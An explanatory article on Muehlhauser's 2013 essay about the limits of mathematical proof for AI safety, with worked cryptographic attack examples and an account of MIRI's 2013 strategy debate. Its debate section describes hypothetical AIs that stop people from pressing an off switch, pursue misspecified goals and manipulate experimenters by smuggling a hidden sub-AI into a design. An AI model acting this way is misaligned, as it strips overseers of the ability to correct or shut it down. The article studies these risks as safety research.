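# Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 Essay on Mathematical Proof and AI Safety

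## What the essay argues

*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* is a short essay that Luke Muehlhauser published on 3 October 2013 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he was then executive director. He argues that a mathematical proof can raise confidence that a computer system is secure or safe but can never make it certain. He takes his evidence from cryptography, then extends the conclusion to safety-critical software and advanced artificial intelligence.

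Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser told Reddit readers in 2012 that it was "basically a math research institute plus an advocacy group", since AIs "are made of math". According to a Computer History Museum biography from those years, he wrote dozens of articles on subjects such as technological forecasting and the cognitive science of rationality. He led MIRI until June 2015, when Nate Soares took over, as Soares announced in *I am Nate Soares, AMA*. The group's goal was what it called Friendly AI, advanced AI that reliably acts in humanity's interest. Much of its research was mathematical logic, and many outsiders concluded that MIRI was promising to prove in advance that an AI would behave well. Muehlhauser considered this a common misunderstanding and wrote the essay partly to correct it.

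### Specifications, proofs and reductions

A formal specification is an exact mathematical statement of what a system must or must not do. A lift's specification might require, for example, that the doors never open while the car is moving. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with software that checks each step, that a system meets its formal specification. Unlike testing, which tries a program on only some inputs, a verification proof covers every input within the specification's scope, including those no tester would think to try.

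However, a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting program by requiring only that its output be in ascending order. A program that discards its input and returns an empty list provably meets this requirement, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Cryptographers usually give a more indirect proof, known as provable security, that breaking a system in a defined way would also solve a problem assumed to be hard. The core of the proof is a reduction, a procedure that uses any efficient attack as a component in an efficient method for solving the hard problem. If no such method exists, no efficient attack of that kind exists either. Muehlhauser opens with the encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979. Rabin proved that anyone able to invert it, and so read the encrypted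 messages, could also find the prime factors of a large number n.

### From cryptography to Friendly AI

Muehlhauser thinks the phrase "provable security" misleads people, especially non-experts, for three reasons. First, a security proof can depend on an unproved assumption. Rabin's theorem, for example, bases the security of his system on the conjecture that factoring is hard, whereas an ordinary mathematical proof rests only on axioms. Second, the formal requirements can be incomplete, and attackers exploit what they leave out, such as a server's error messages or the electrical power a chip draws while it computes. Third, the proof can contain an error that nobody noticed. Muehlhauser's example is a digital signature scheme from 2007, which other researchers broke two years later.

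In his general conclusion, Muehlhauser keeps only two of these three reasons for doubt. Nobody can be completely certain that the specification is right or that the proof is free of error. He does not explain why he omits the third, the unproved assumption that factoring is hard, though there is a good reason to. A proof that factoring is hard would close the gap in Rabin's argument but leave the other two doubts in place. Many proofs about ordinary software need no hardness assumption, although they do assume that the hardware behaves as the mathematics describes.

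Muehlhauser extends both doubts beyond cryptography. Engineers sometimes call a system "provably safe" after formally verifying some or all of its software against safety criteria, but the criteria may omit something people care about, and a long proof may contain a mistake. Later that month, in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he offered autopilot software as an "imperfect analogy" for building an AI to be safe from the ground up. Autopilot engineers choose a very different architecture from the one they would pick if they only wanted to solve the problem with little design effort.

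He turns last to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad ability across intellectual tasks instead of skill at one. He expects specification to be much harder here than in security or safety, because stating what "friendliness" is involves a good deal of philosophy, and humans are, in his words, "notoriously bad at philosophy". People don't agree on what humanity's interest is in the way that the lift's designers agree on what an accident is, and nobody has a mathematical statement of it.

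All of Muehlhauser's detailed cases come from cryptography, and he names no formally verified program that later failed. His cases are enough to establish that the two doubts exist wherever somebody proves a system correct, since that takes little evidence. Showing how large the doubts are outside cryptography would take much more evidence, so his argument leaves that open.

People around MIRI had already discussed that gap. In the online thread where Muehlhauser had announced his appointment as executive director, one commenter feared that someone would prove an AI design safe and that the proof, or its formal definition of safety, would then turn out to be wrong. The commenter pointed out that cryptographers still made such mistakes after decades of practice, and that AI researchers might not have decades. Another participant replied that proofs that an algorithm is correct seem to fail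 less often than proofs that a cryptographic system is unbreakable. The objection is fair, because cryptographic systems, unlike sorting programs, face opponents who look for whatever the specification left out. But an AI that searches hard for ways to reach its goals could exploit omissions in its own specification in a similar way, and cryptography would then be the better comparison.

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a forum post that Kaj Sotala helped to write while MIRI was still the Singularity Institute, contains the same warning that a friendliness proof "may simply be wrong". It also raises the concern that whoever builds the proved design will introduce their own compromises and errors. In the comments, a cryptography research assistant recalled a theorem from a major peer-reviewed journal that was disproved when a student tried to implement it and somebody found a counterexample.

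### How much confidence a proof supports

Muehlhauser attaches no numbers to his argument, but invented ones make its structure clearer. Suppose that the assumptions behind a proof hold with probability 0.95. Given that they hold, suppose that the specification is adequate with probability 0.9, and given both, that the proof is sound with probability 0.99. If all three conditions are met, the system is safe. The chance of that is

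0.95 × 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.85

so the proof supports about 85% confidence. The product also indicates where effort pays. Making the proof itself flawless would raise the figure only to 0.855, while improving the specification from 0.9 to 0.99 would raise it to about 0.93. If specification is the weakest part of a friendliness proof, as Muehlhauser believes, better proof-checking can do little for the total.

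The 0.85 is a lower bound, because a system can be safe even if its proof fails. An attacker may never find the gap in the specification, or the theorem may be true even though the argument for it is mistaken. The probability of safety is therefore 0.85 plus the remaining 0.15 multiplied by the chance that the system is safe anyway. If that chance were one half, the total would be 0.925.

Something like this happens regularly in mathematics. Muehlhauser cites an earlier essay, Gwern Branwen's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, which collects cases of published proofs that were wrong. In most of them, the result still held. When German publishers prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct the many errors. She worked for three years, and all but one of the theorems could stand without major changes to their statements. Branwen concedes that the evidence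 is anecdotal. It may also not carry over to engineered systems, because mathematicians tend to choose theorems that their intuition already favours, and nobody has a comparable intuition about whether a new AI design is safe.

### The dispute over "provably friendly"

In the essay's longest footnote, Muehlhauser writes that MIRI staff try to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly". Critics have often accused Yudkowsky of advocating "provably friendly" AGI, but Muehlhauser has been unable to find him using the phrase. He guesses that if Yudkowsky did use it, he probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, not about its behaviour in the physical world.

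On 16 October 2014, Muehlhauser added to the footnote after a reader sent him several passages from Yudkowsky's writings. In an October 2008 post, Yudkowsky used the phrase "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it, and in a blog comment that month he mentioned a Friendly AI that "(provably correctly) self-improves". That December he described programmers creating a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", and called this the only way he could see to aim precisely enough to create a Friendly AI. The fourth passage came from a mailing list in September 2005. The critics' association therefore had a basis in Yudkowsky's own writing, where "provably correct" appeared directly in front of "Friendly AI". The passages also support Muehlhauser's guess about the meaning, because three of the four use the idea of proof to describe how the AI would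 modify itself.

Muehlhauser found Yudkowsky's 2005 remark the clearest. In it, Yudkowsky granted that a formal proof is not certain, since its axioms might be inconsistent. But he argued that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, because there are "no independent sources of failure."

The longer a handwritten proof is, the more likely it is to contain an error. If a mathematician makes an undetected error in 0.1% of steps, a ten-step proof has about a 99% chance of having no such errors (0.999 to the power of 10), and a ten-thousand-step proof has about a 0.005% chance (0.999 to the power of 10,000). A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated rules. It applies the same test to step 9,000 as to step 9, so lapses of attention do not accumulate.

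Users still have to trust the axioms and the checker. Kanabar (2023), in a thesis on compilers proven to translate programs faithfully into machine code, writes that such guarantees "demand faith only in a minimal trusted computing base", the small core that users have to take on trust. Yudkowsky's equality is a little too strong in practice, since a longer proof gives a bug in the checker more chances to matter, but it is still far closer to the truth than the arithmetic of hand proofs would suggest.

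The point mattered to Yudkowsky because he expected an advanced AI to modify itself many times. In a comment on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, he rejected the idea of "some imaginary 100% perfect safety concept". He wanted something like proof because, over a billion modifications, even a small independent chance of each one warping the AI's goals adds up to near certainty. If the chance is one in a billion per modification, the chance of at least one failure is still about 63%. He thought it possible to avoid a separate risk at each early modification because these would take place inside a computer chip, a highly deterministic environment. Such a proof would guard against accumulating errors but not against a bad specification, since an AI that provably preserves its goals would also preserve mistaken ones.

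MIRI staff made the same distinction in a 2014 forum discussion, when critics again said that the group meant to build a provably friendly AI. They answered that nobody could write a formal specification that includes the entire universe and then verify an AI against it, and that formal methods never definitively prove today's safety-critical software safe either. They said that proofs of particular internal properties give more assurance, other things being equal, that a system will behave as its designers intend. One critic asked whether that meant more assurance than nothing or more than informal methods, which is the harder comparison. Another suspected that MIRI had kept its research programme and changed the reasons for it. A participant more sympathetic to MIRI pointed out that Muehlhauser's explicit disclaimer was in a footnote, where readers could miss it.

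Yudkowsky and Soares have since stated the disclaimer prominently. The online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page titled *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, and their answer is "No." They think it is probably impossible, even in principle, to prove that a superintelligence will be good, because any such proof depends on a theory of the physical world that may be mistaken. Their example is the rowhammer attack on computer memory. A proof based on a chip's circuit diagram might show that a program cannot alter a certain memory cell, but an attacker can alter that cell without writing to it by rapidly changing the cells on either side, which disturbs it electromagnetically.

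Near the end of the essay, Muehlhauser takes a much stronger position. He sums up MIRI's message about Friendly AI as saying that it might work if its builders prove it correct, and "definitely won't work" if they don't. The first claim follows from the rest of the essay, but the second doesn't, and he gives no argument for it. In terms of the example above, the second claim sets the chance that a system is safe without a valid proof at zero, although he elsewhere describes proof as a useful complement to other methods such as testing. He explains in a footnote that MIRI did not expect to verify an entire AGI, and that early systems might have several layers, of which only the "top" control layer would be open to proofs of correctness. This reduces how much has to be proved, but it doesn't explain why an AI without such a proof must fail.

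## Three cryptographic systems whose proofs fell short

### Rabin's encryption system

Rabin's security proof is correct, but an attacker can use it to break his system. *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization* (Rabin 1979) describes a system in which each user chooses two large primes, p and q, keeps them secret and publishes their product n. In the simplest version, a sender encrypts a message, written as a number, by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by n. Decrypting means finding a square root modulo n, which is easy for someone who knows p and q. There are normally four such roots, and the receiver has to work out which is the message.

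Rabin's reduction turns any method of finding these roots into a method of factoring n. Suppose you have a program that returns one square root of any number that has one. You pick a random number k, square it modulo n and give the program only the result, so its answer can't depend on which of the four roots you started from. Half the time it returns k or −k, which doesn't help. Otherwise it returns a different root, k₁. Because k² and k₁² agree modulo n, the product (k − k₁)(k + k₁) is a multiple of pq, and in this case p divides one factor and q divides the other. The greatest common divisor (gcd) of k − k₁ and n is then p or q. This takes two tries on average. Even a program that worked for only one number in a thousand would yield the factors after about 2,000 runs. Nobody had such a theorem for RSA, the best-known rival system, so breaking RSA might be easier than factoring.

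The theorem covers an attacker who has only the public number n. But the proof works with anything that returns square roots, including the key holder. Take n = 77. The attacker squares 10, gets 100, which is 23 modulo 77, and sends 23 as if it were an encrypted message. Its square roots are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the key holder decrypts it as 45 and the attacker sees the answer, the attacker computes

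gcd(45 − 10, 77) = gcd(35, 77) = 7

and has factored n. An answer of 32 would give the other factor, 11, while 10 and 67 would give nothing. According to Williams (1980), whom Muehlhauser cites in the essay on the MIRI blog, Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, pointed out this weakness soon after Rabin's report appeared.

Cryptographers call this a chosen-ciphertext attack, and the request need not look suspicious. Koblitz and Menezes (2010), in *Intractable Problems in Cryptography*, give an example using a simple form of another system, ElGamal. Cynthia wants to read a bid that her competitor Bob has sent to Alice. She adds a random value to the encrypted bid. She then tells Alice that she has lost an old message and has only this encrypted copy, and asks for the text. Alice's computer decrypts the message, which it does not recognize. Cynthia subtracts her value from the answer to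 get the bid. With Rabin's system, the same trick could give her the private key.

Rabin guarded against this danger when the system was used for signing, but not when it was used for decryption. Signing, like decryption, means taking a square root, and he noted that an adversary might submit messages for signature in the hope of learning the factors. His signer therefore adds a random suffix to each message and scrambles the result with a hash function. With a 60-bit suffix, the adversary has no effective control over which number's square root the signer takes.

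In Muehlhauser's terms, the specification was incomplete because Rabin's definition of an attack left out an attacker who gets answers from the key holder. This attack needs no advance in factoring and doesn't contradict anything Rabin proved.

### Error messages and power consumption

Attackers can often succeed with much less than a full decryption. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked an early version of RSA encryption using only the error messages returned after failed attempts. Encryption software usually adds random padding to a message and puts the result into a fixed format. If an attacker alters an encrypted message so that it decrypts to the wrong format, the receiver rejects it. The type of error, or the time it takes to arrive, can reveal a little about the hidden text, and the attacker can repeat the process to learn more.

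Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, trace this problem through TLS, the protocol that encrypts much internet traffic. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that one of its main encryption methods was secure, and he assured readers that implementations using it were safe. His proof was mathematically correct but left out the padding. In 2003 four researchers recovered text by learning whether the receiver had rejected a message for bad padding or for a bad authentication code. A 2006 revision removed most of the time difference between the two rejections, and the remainder seemed too small to exploit. In 2011 another team proved the revised method secure, provided receivers never reveal why decryption failed. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson exploited the remaining time difference. The 2018 version of TLS dropped the method.

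Other side channels come from the hardware. A chip's power consumption and electromagnetic radiation can vary with the secret bits it processes, and an attacker who records enough of either can sometimes work out the key. Engineers can add dummy steps so that a 0 and a 1 look alike from outside. But this helps an attacker who can make the chip malfunction at a chosen moment, because a fault in a dummy step leaves the output unchanged, revealing which steps are dummies. Koblitz and Menezes consider it hopeless to seek a formal model that covers every side channel, since the leaks depend on how the device is built and how close the attacker can get. They recommend ad hoc countermeasures instead.

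### A signature scheme for internet routing

Muehlhauser's example of a faulty proof comes from *Ordered Multisignatures and Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signatures, with Applications to Secure Routing* (Boldyreva, Gentry and colleagues, 2007). The networks that make up the internet announce routes to one another, and each network that passes on an announcement adds a step to the route. If every network signs its step, an unauthorised network cannot extend the route, but the number of signatures grows with each step. An aggregate signature scheme compresses them into one signature of fixed length. In the 2007 scheme, a network's identity, such as its IP address, also served as its public key, so routers did not have to store a key and certificate for every other network. The only earlier scheme of this kind that worked without extra rounds of messages required the signers to agree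 each time on a number that none of them had used before. The 2007 scheme removed this requirement.

Its security rested on a new problem called M-LRSW, a modification of one that Lysyanskaya, Rivest, Sahai and Wolf had introduced in 1999. The setting is a group containing a prime number p of elements, which one can add together and multiply by ordinary numbers. The elements U, V and P are public, and another element, S, is secret. The solver submits a number m to an oracle, an imaginary helper that answers queries. The oracle picks a fresh random number r, which it does not reveal, and returns three elements:

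X = mrU + S

Y = rV + S

Z = rP

The solver can repeat this with other values of m. To succeed, it must produce a valid triple for some number m′ that it has not asked the oracle about. The triples have nearly the same form as signatures, with m in place of the message, so solving M-LRSW is close to forging a signature.

Boldyreva and colleagues cautioned that this problem was "as-yet untested by cryptanalysts". To support the claim that it was hard, they offered Theorem 5.1, which is set in the generic group model, where a solver can carry out the group's operations but cannot exploit the way a computer represents its elements. According to the theorem, such a solver would need on the order of √p steps. For groups of the usual size, with p near 2¹⁶⁰, that is about 2⁸⁰ steps, far too many to be practical at the time.

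Hwang, Lee and Yung (2009), in *Universal Forgery of the Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signature Scheme*, solved the problem with two answers from the oracle and a pair of linear equations. They mixed two valid triples in such proportions that the mixture was itself a valid triple. For submitted numbers m₁ and m₂ and a target m′, the attacker finds weights β₁ and β₂ such that, modulo p,

β₁ + β₂ = 1

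β₁/m₁ + β₂/m₂ = 1/m′

Suppose p = 11, m₁ = 2, m₂ = 3 and the target is 5. Modulo 11, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves remainder 1. Likewise, dividing by 3 means multiplying by 4, and dividing by 5 means multiplying by 9. The second equation becomes 6β₁ + 4β₂ = 9, and the weights are 8 and 4. The forged triple is

Y′ = 8Y₁ + 4Y₂

Z′ = 8Z₁ + 4Z₂

X′ = 9X₁ + 3X₂

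where 9 and 3 are the weights multiplied by 5/2 and 5/3 modulo 11. To check it, write r′ for 8r₁ + 4r₂. Then Z′ is r′P. Y′ is r′V + 12S, which equals r′V + S because 12 is 1 modulo 11. X′ is (18r₁ + 9r₂)U + 12S, which equals 5r′U + S. This is exactly what the oracle would have returned for the number 5 if it had picked r′. The attacker never learns r₁, r₂ or S, and the method needs no more steps when p is enormous. By the same method, anyone holding two of a signer's signatures on different messages can forge that signer's signature on any message.

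Hwang and colleagues confirmed that the reduction was correct, so the scheme would have been secure if M-LRSW had been hard. But that assumption was false, and the proof of the theorem meant to justify it was faulty. Koblitz and Menezes note that the attack works in any group of order p, which makes it a direct counterexample to Theorem 5.1. They say the four-page proof in effect assumed that an attacker could only query the oracle, try rudimentary calculations and wait for two elements to coincide, and did not account for an attacker who could solve an equation. Lipton (2010), in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, originally described the attackers as using features of the group that the generic model had excluded, which would have made the specification incomplete. A commenter signing as "adam", who wrote of "our paper", replied that the attack works inside the model and that the proof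 had a bug, and Lipton thanked him for the correction.

Muehlhauser names the wrong scheme when he writes that Hwang and colleagues broke the "OMS" protocol. They broke the identity-based sequential aggregate scheme. OMS stands for ordered multisignatures, the other scheme in the 2007 paper, in which several signers sign the same message and the signature also proves the order in which they signed. The attack does not affect OMS, whose security proof rests on the standard assumption that the computational Diffie-Hellman problem is hard. The mistake probably came from *The brave new world of bodacious assumptions in cryptography*, the 2010 article by Koblitz and Menezes in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* that Muehlhauser cites. In a note dated 9 August 2010, three years before the essay, Koblitz and Menezes corrected the same confusion in a companion paper and added that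 the *Notices* article needed the same change. Muehlhauser's point still holds, because he is right about Theorem 5.1.

In a corrected version of their paper, Boldyreva and colleagues replaced the broken scheme with a slightly more efficient one, with a new assumption and a new proof in the generic group model. This time they wrote that they did not consider the assumption particularly natural, and that readers should probably regard the scheme as secure only within that model.

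### Bluetooth pairing

Few people ever depended on the 2007 scheme, but the number of Bluetooth products shipped each year is roughly half the world's population. When an owner pairs two devices, such as a phone and a car, the devices first agree on a secret key. In one of the main pairing modes, each device then displays a six-digit number, and the owner presses OK if the numbers match. The comparison is meant to expose an intruder who sits between the devices and alters what they send.

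The devices agree on the key using an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation and can be added together to get further points. Starting from a public point P, one device picks a secret number a and sends the point A = aP, while the other picks b and sends B = bP. Both can then compute the point abP, and its x-coordinate becomes the key. There is no known practical way to compute the key from A and B alone. The devices then calculate the six digits from the x-coordinates of A and B and two random numbers they have exchanged.

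In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called "a rigorous proof of security" for this mode. He considered the work important because people had often found flaws in unproven protocols, sometimes many years after release. In 2018, five years after Muehlhauser's essay, Biham and Neumann published an attack that worked against all Bluetooth implementations.

In their attack, an intruder leaves both x-coordinates alone and replaces both y-coordinates with 0. The six digits depend only on the x-coordinates, so they still match and the owner presses OK. Under the formulas the devices use, multiplying a point with y = 0 by any even number gives the group's zero element. A device whose secret number is even therefore gets this element, which many implementations store as (0, 0), and uses 0 as its key. Both secret numbers are even about 25% of the time, and then the two devices share a key that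 the intruder knows.

Lindell had proved the security of a slightly different protocol. He treated the curve as an abstract group whose elements have no coordinates, so in his version the six digits depended on the whole of A and B. The intruder's change would have made the two displays in that version disagree with probability 0.999999. The altered points also do not lie on Bluetooth's curve, so a device that checked for this would have rejected them.

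This specification was also incomplete, but in a different way from Rabin's. Rabin described his system accurately but underestimated what an attacker might obtain. Lindell's simplified description left out the part of the system that the attackers later used. Muehlhauser's warning about formal requirements needs to be broader to cover this case, because engineers can state the right requirement but prove it for a system slightly different from the one they ship.

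### Critics and defenders of provable security

Muehlhauser took much of his case against the phrase "provable security" from Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argue that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing papers. They prefer to speak of a security "argument". They point out that outsiders hear certainty in the word "proof" and may see no reason to examine a protocol that somebody has already proved secure.

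Many cryptographers were furious. In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, a reply to an earlier version of the critique, Goldreich (2006) wrote that it felt ridiculous to answer such a claim and accused the pair of basic philosophical errors. Another article by Koblitz in the *Notices* drew more angry letters. In *The Koblitz Controversy*, Katz (2007) found some valid points in the earlier papers but rejected their conclusions and tone. He later wrote, in a comment on Lipton's post, that any cryptographer who cares about practice understands the limits of proofs and still regards them as "an essential first step". In *My take on the Koblitz affair*, Aaronson (2007) pointed readers who wanted the substance of the quarrel to a reply by Ivan Damgård. Muehlhauser also cites Damgård to support the view that reductions remain useful.

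By 2019 the two sides disagreed less. Koblitz and Menezes wrote that year that it would be wrong to reject security proofs for failing to meet the standards of pure mathematics. Writing a proof pushes authors towards precise and complete descriptions, and a proof rules out whole classes of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest. An obstacle in constructing a reduction can also reveal a real weakness, which the designer can then remove.

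Lipton's own experience supports the claim about precision. In 1979 Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published a way for two people to play poker at a distance without a trusted dealer, using encrypted cards. Lipton noticed that their encryption preserved one mathematical property of each card's number (whether it is a perfect square modulo a certain prime), which let the dealer control who got the aces. Rivest's fix, sent by return mail, still leaked a few bits to the other player. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali later devised a protocol that avoided these leaks. Years afterward, they told Lipton that his attack had influenced their work on semantic security, a definition under which an encrypted message reveals essentially nothing about its contents. A proof that a system meets this definition rules out every leak the definition covers, whereas an informal repair might leave another leak.

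Definitions of security now also cover the weakness in Rabin's system, and cryptographers routinely aim for security against chosen-ciphertext attacks. For example, Cash, Kiltz and Shoup designed a version of ElGamal and proved it secure against them, treating its hash function as ideal and assuming only that the classical Diffie-Hellman problem is hard. Koblitz and Menezes call this "a nice result". They contrast it with proofs based on contrived new problems, of which M-LRSW is one of their main examples, and think such proofs tell users little. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, take the other side of the dispute but agree with much of this. They hold that a cryptographic system without a proof offers no guarantees, and that proofs are "only as good as the assumptions they are based on".

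These cases don't show how often security proofs fail, since Muehlhauser, Koblitz and Menezes chose them because they were failures. Another commenter on Lipton's post objected that cryptographers have proved and re-proved the field's central results with great care. This objection is fair for the 2007 scheme, which was new and had received little scrutiny. It is less convincing for TLS and Bluetooth, where the mathematics was sound or nearly so and the problem was that the model differed from the product.

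A proof can also lead designers to remove a protection. Krawczyk designed a variant of MQV, an established key agreement protocol, and wrote a security proof for it. To make the protocol faster, he left out a step that checked the other party's public key, because the proof seemed to hold without it. MQV's designers had included that step to stop a known attack. Krawczyk's proof had flaws, and the old attack worked against some versions of his protocol.

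## MIRI's bet on theory over experiment

The cryptographic cases concern proofs that fell short, so they cannot test Muehlhauser's claim that an AI "definitely won't work" if its builders don't prove it correct. Yudkowsky made a very similar claim in a 2012 reply to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He wrote that if you prove an AI's self-modification stable, "the AI might work", but with no proofs at all "doom is guaranteed". A participant in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), an online discussion, searched for a statement of this view and found nothing closer than Yudkowsky's sentence. The participant added that stable self-modification is a much narrower idea than an AI that is beneficial to run. Muehlhauser's claim is broader than Yudkowsky's because it is about proving a Friendly AI correct.

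### Why MIRI distrusted testing

Engineers usually learn from failures, but MIRI thought the builders of a self-improving AI might get no second try, because an AI with the wrong goals could become too capable for anyone to correct. Yudkowsky's later essay *AGI Ruin* argues that such an AI could learn from less evidence than people need and could soon stop depending on human infrastructure. It also argues that, by default, nothing would make this happen slowly enough for people to react.

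MIRI also doubted that tests of a weak system would predict how a strong one behaves. Yudkowsky explained why on 27 October 2013, in the conversation where Muehlhauser offered his autopilot analogy. According to the transcript Open Philanthropy published, he trusted statistics as long as every trial was a draw from the same barrel. After a thousand good draws, he would put the chance that the next one is bad below 1 in 1,000. But when an AI that behaved well in 10,000 simulations acts in the real world, it is drawing from a different barrel. Yudkowsky called this a context change, and he expected superintelligence to bring many changes that no earlier test could have included.

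The problem is worse if errors accumulate, as he worries they could. For a 99% chance that none of a billion self-modifications corrupts the AI's goals, each can carry a risk of at most about 1 in 100 billion, assuming the risks are independent. To establish this by testing, the builders would need about 100 billion tests without a failure, by Laplace's rule. Those tests would also have to resemble the later modifications, which a much more capable version of the AI would design.

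This is a good argument against relying on repeated trials alone, but it doesn't establish that an unproved AI must fail, because it assumes the risks are independent. Suppose the builders have an unproved method of checking modifications, and there is a 60% chance that it always works. The chance of success then stays at 60% or more however many modifications the AI makes, because the uncertainty is about the method. In his comment on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Yudkowsky gave a more modest reason for his approach, which was that he hadn't yet thought of any way to avoid it. That is a reason to work on proofs, but it doesn't rule out a method he hadn't thought of.

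Paul Christiano, who was developing a probabilistic approach to logic with MIRI in 2013, later doubted that self-modification needed special treatment. In a passage quoted in the 2019 thread, he argued that an AI with human-level reasoning would handle self-modification like any other decision under uncertainty. He thought researchers would probably solve the problem on the way to building such an AI, or could safely leave it to the AI.

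### The conversation of October 2013

Karnofsky had called the meeting because he often heard two scientists he knew criticise MIRI's strategy. They were Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in machine learning, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser told them that MIRI was holding workshops for researchers to work on the theory of Friendly AI, because nobody else seemed likely to do it. Muehlhauser expected the easiest route to AGI to be "some massive kluge" of machine learning and specialised algorithms.

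Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a vision system that Google had trained statistically into a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky said he would happily do so, provided the learning algorithm was well understood and made no decisions about policy. He wanted rigour where the AI changes its own code, but not theorems about the outside world, because he thought formal logic suited transistors but not the environment. Muehlhauser compared the plan to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts, prove properties of others and add spare hardware. Steinhardt thought the comparison favoured MIRI, since a Mars rover works in an extremely restricted environment.

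Everyone accepted that a general AI would be much harder to predict than a rover. Amodei then asked whether researchers should respond by trying harder to get formal guarantees or by thinking in more statistical terms. Steinhardt favoured statistics. Yudkowsky doubted that a statistical testing procedure could justify even 90% confidence in a superintelligence, though he added that he did not favour formal systems in their current form.

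The longest argument was over whether an AI could be dangerous without first failing in obvious ways. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that makes people happy because that is its only way of getting smiles. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiling faces directly, it covers the world with them. Steinhardt found this AI "extraordinarily dysfunctional". He argued that the world changes all the time, so a system this brittle would break down long before it became superintelligent. Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs would first make mistakes that disabled them.

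Yudkowsky replied that his imaginary AI fully understood the difference between happiness and a smile, but its programmers had misunderstood what it was pursuing. He thought that false beliefs tend to be exposed because they lead to failed predictions, which the healthy parts of the system can notice. If 10% of an AI's values change, the other 90% get no evidence from the world that anything is wrong. This answers the claim that capable systems must have sound goals, but people might still notice odd behaviour in weaker systems and learn from it, which was closer to Amodei's point.

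Karnofsky agreed that somebody would eventually have to solve the philosophical problems, but wanted to wait until researchers had an AI they could experiment on. He thought Friendly AI was so hard that MIRI had essentially no chance without better tools. Yudkowsky worried that an advanced AI would manipulate the people experimenting on it. If asked to design a facility that cures malaria, for example, it might include a small AI of its own under the label "malaria efficiency cure efficiency enhancer". Amodei answered that tools for inspecting the AI's predictions should reveal that it predicts a different future with the extra component. Yudkowsky conceded that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because making an AI's reasoning transparent was easier. Amodei called this the linchpin of the debate.

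Specification came up again when Yudkowsky and Steinhardt discussed an off switch. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that pursues goals but lets people shut it down. Steinhardt proposed a formal requirement that whenever a certain input changes from 0 to 1, the program must stop within a fixed number of operations. A programmer could prove that the AI meets this requirement. But an AI trying to build the tallest possible stack of blocks would have a reason to stop anyone from pressing the switch, since it can't build after it shuts down. It could block the person's hand and still meet the requirement, because the input would never change. Steinhardt agreed, but thought researchers first needed a better way to describe an AI as part of its environment.

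Yudkowsky expected only about 10% of the work on Friendly AI to go into specifying how the AI should arrive at its values. The other 90% would go into building the rest of the AI so that this specification kept working as the AI improved itself. This is in tension with Muehlhauser's essay from the same month, where he described specification as the hardest part. Steinhardt, too, was much more interested in how an AI could learn what people want than in the logical problem MIRI had recently been working on.

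### Löb's theorem and human reasoning

That problem comes from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Suppose an AI replaces itself with a successor only after proving that the successor is safe, and the successor acts only after proving that its action is safe. The first AI could try to argue that whatever the successor proves is true, so its actions will be safe. If both use the same proof system, this argument requires the AI to prove, within that system, that whatever the system proves is true. Löb's theorem shows that a system able to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can already prove P. A system that could prove this for every statement could therefore prove false ones, such as 0 = 1. A consistent system cannot prove that all its own proofs are correct, so the AI cannot use this argument to approve even a trivial change to itself.

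MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky told the group that it might not turn out to be an obstacle to real AI, and that it was valuable because it was precise enough for other people to work on. Steinhardt had heard him say so several times and had taken him to mean that the obstacle was minor.

In an online discussion, Steinhardt objected that MIRI had produced no concrete example of a system that would run into the obstacle. His experience with software verification suggested that systems could avoid it. For example, a program considering a new method of choosing actions could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every move between groups that the new method might allow. Checking this simplified model is a routine calculation. The model may include moves that never happen, but if it contains no dangerous moves, neither does the real program.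 Some safe methods would fail the check, but the program can choose one that passes.

A participant in MIRI's workshops replied that this works only if you can examine the new program in detail. The builders of the first AI in a long series can't examine the millionth, which a much cleverer predecessor will design on principles they don't know. They have to argue that each AI builds only safe successors, and the first AI has to be able to make the same argument. The participant also said that many of the logical obstacles also apply to systems that reason by rules of thumb, and that if some don't, researchers should find out why.

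The participant imagined a copy of Steinhardt's brain running on a computer and making billions of changes to itself. Using ordinary human judgement, the participant argued, the copy would either end up with different values or stop early for lack of confidence. Steinhardt agreed with the participant about where they differed. He thought human reasoning made it likely that some similar kind of reasoning could safely modify itself without being subject to Löb's theorem, even if human reasoning could not. Neither had an example of such reasoning or an argument that it was impossible, so both were guessing about methods nobody had yet invented.

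### Can tests replace proofs?

The person whose question began the 2019 discussion distinguished the normative claim that it would be irresponsible to build powerful AI without something close to a proof that it will be beneficial from the empirical claim that catastrophe is nearly inevitable without something like a proof. The questioner rejected the empirical claim and had noticed that people who at first endorsed it often turned out to mean the normative one. "Definitely won't work" is an empirical claim, and much of the sympathy for it may come from the same confusion.

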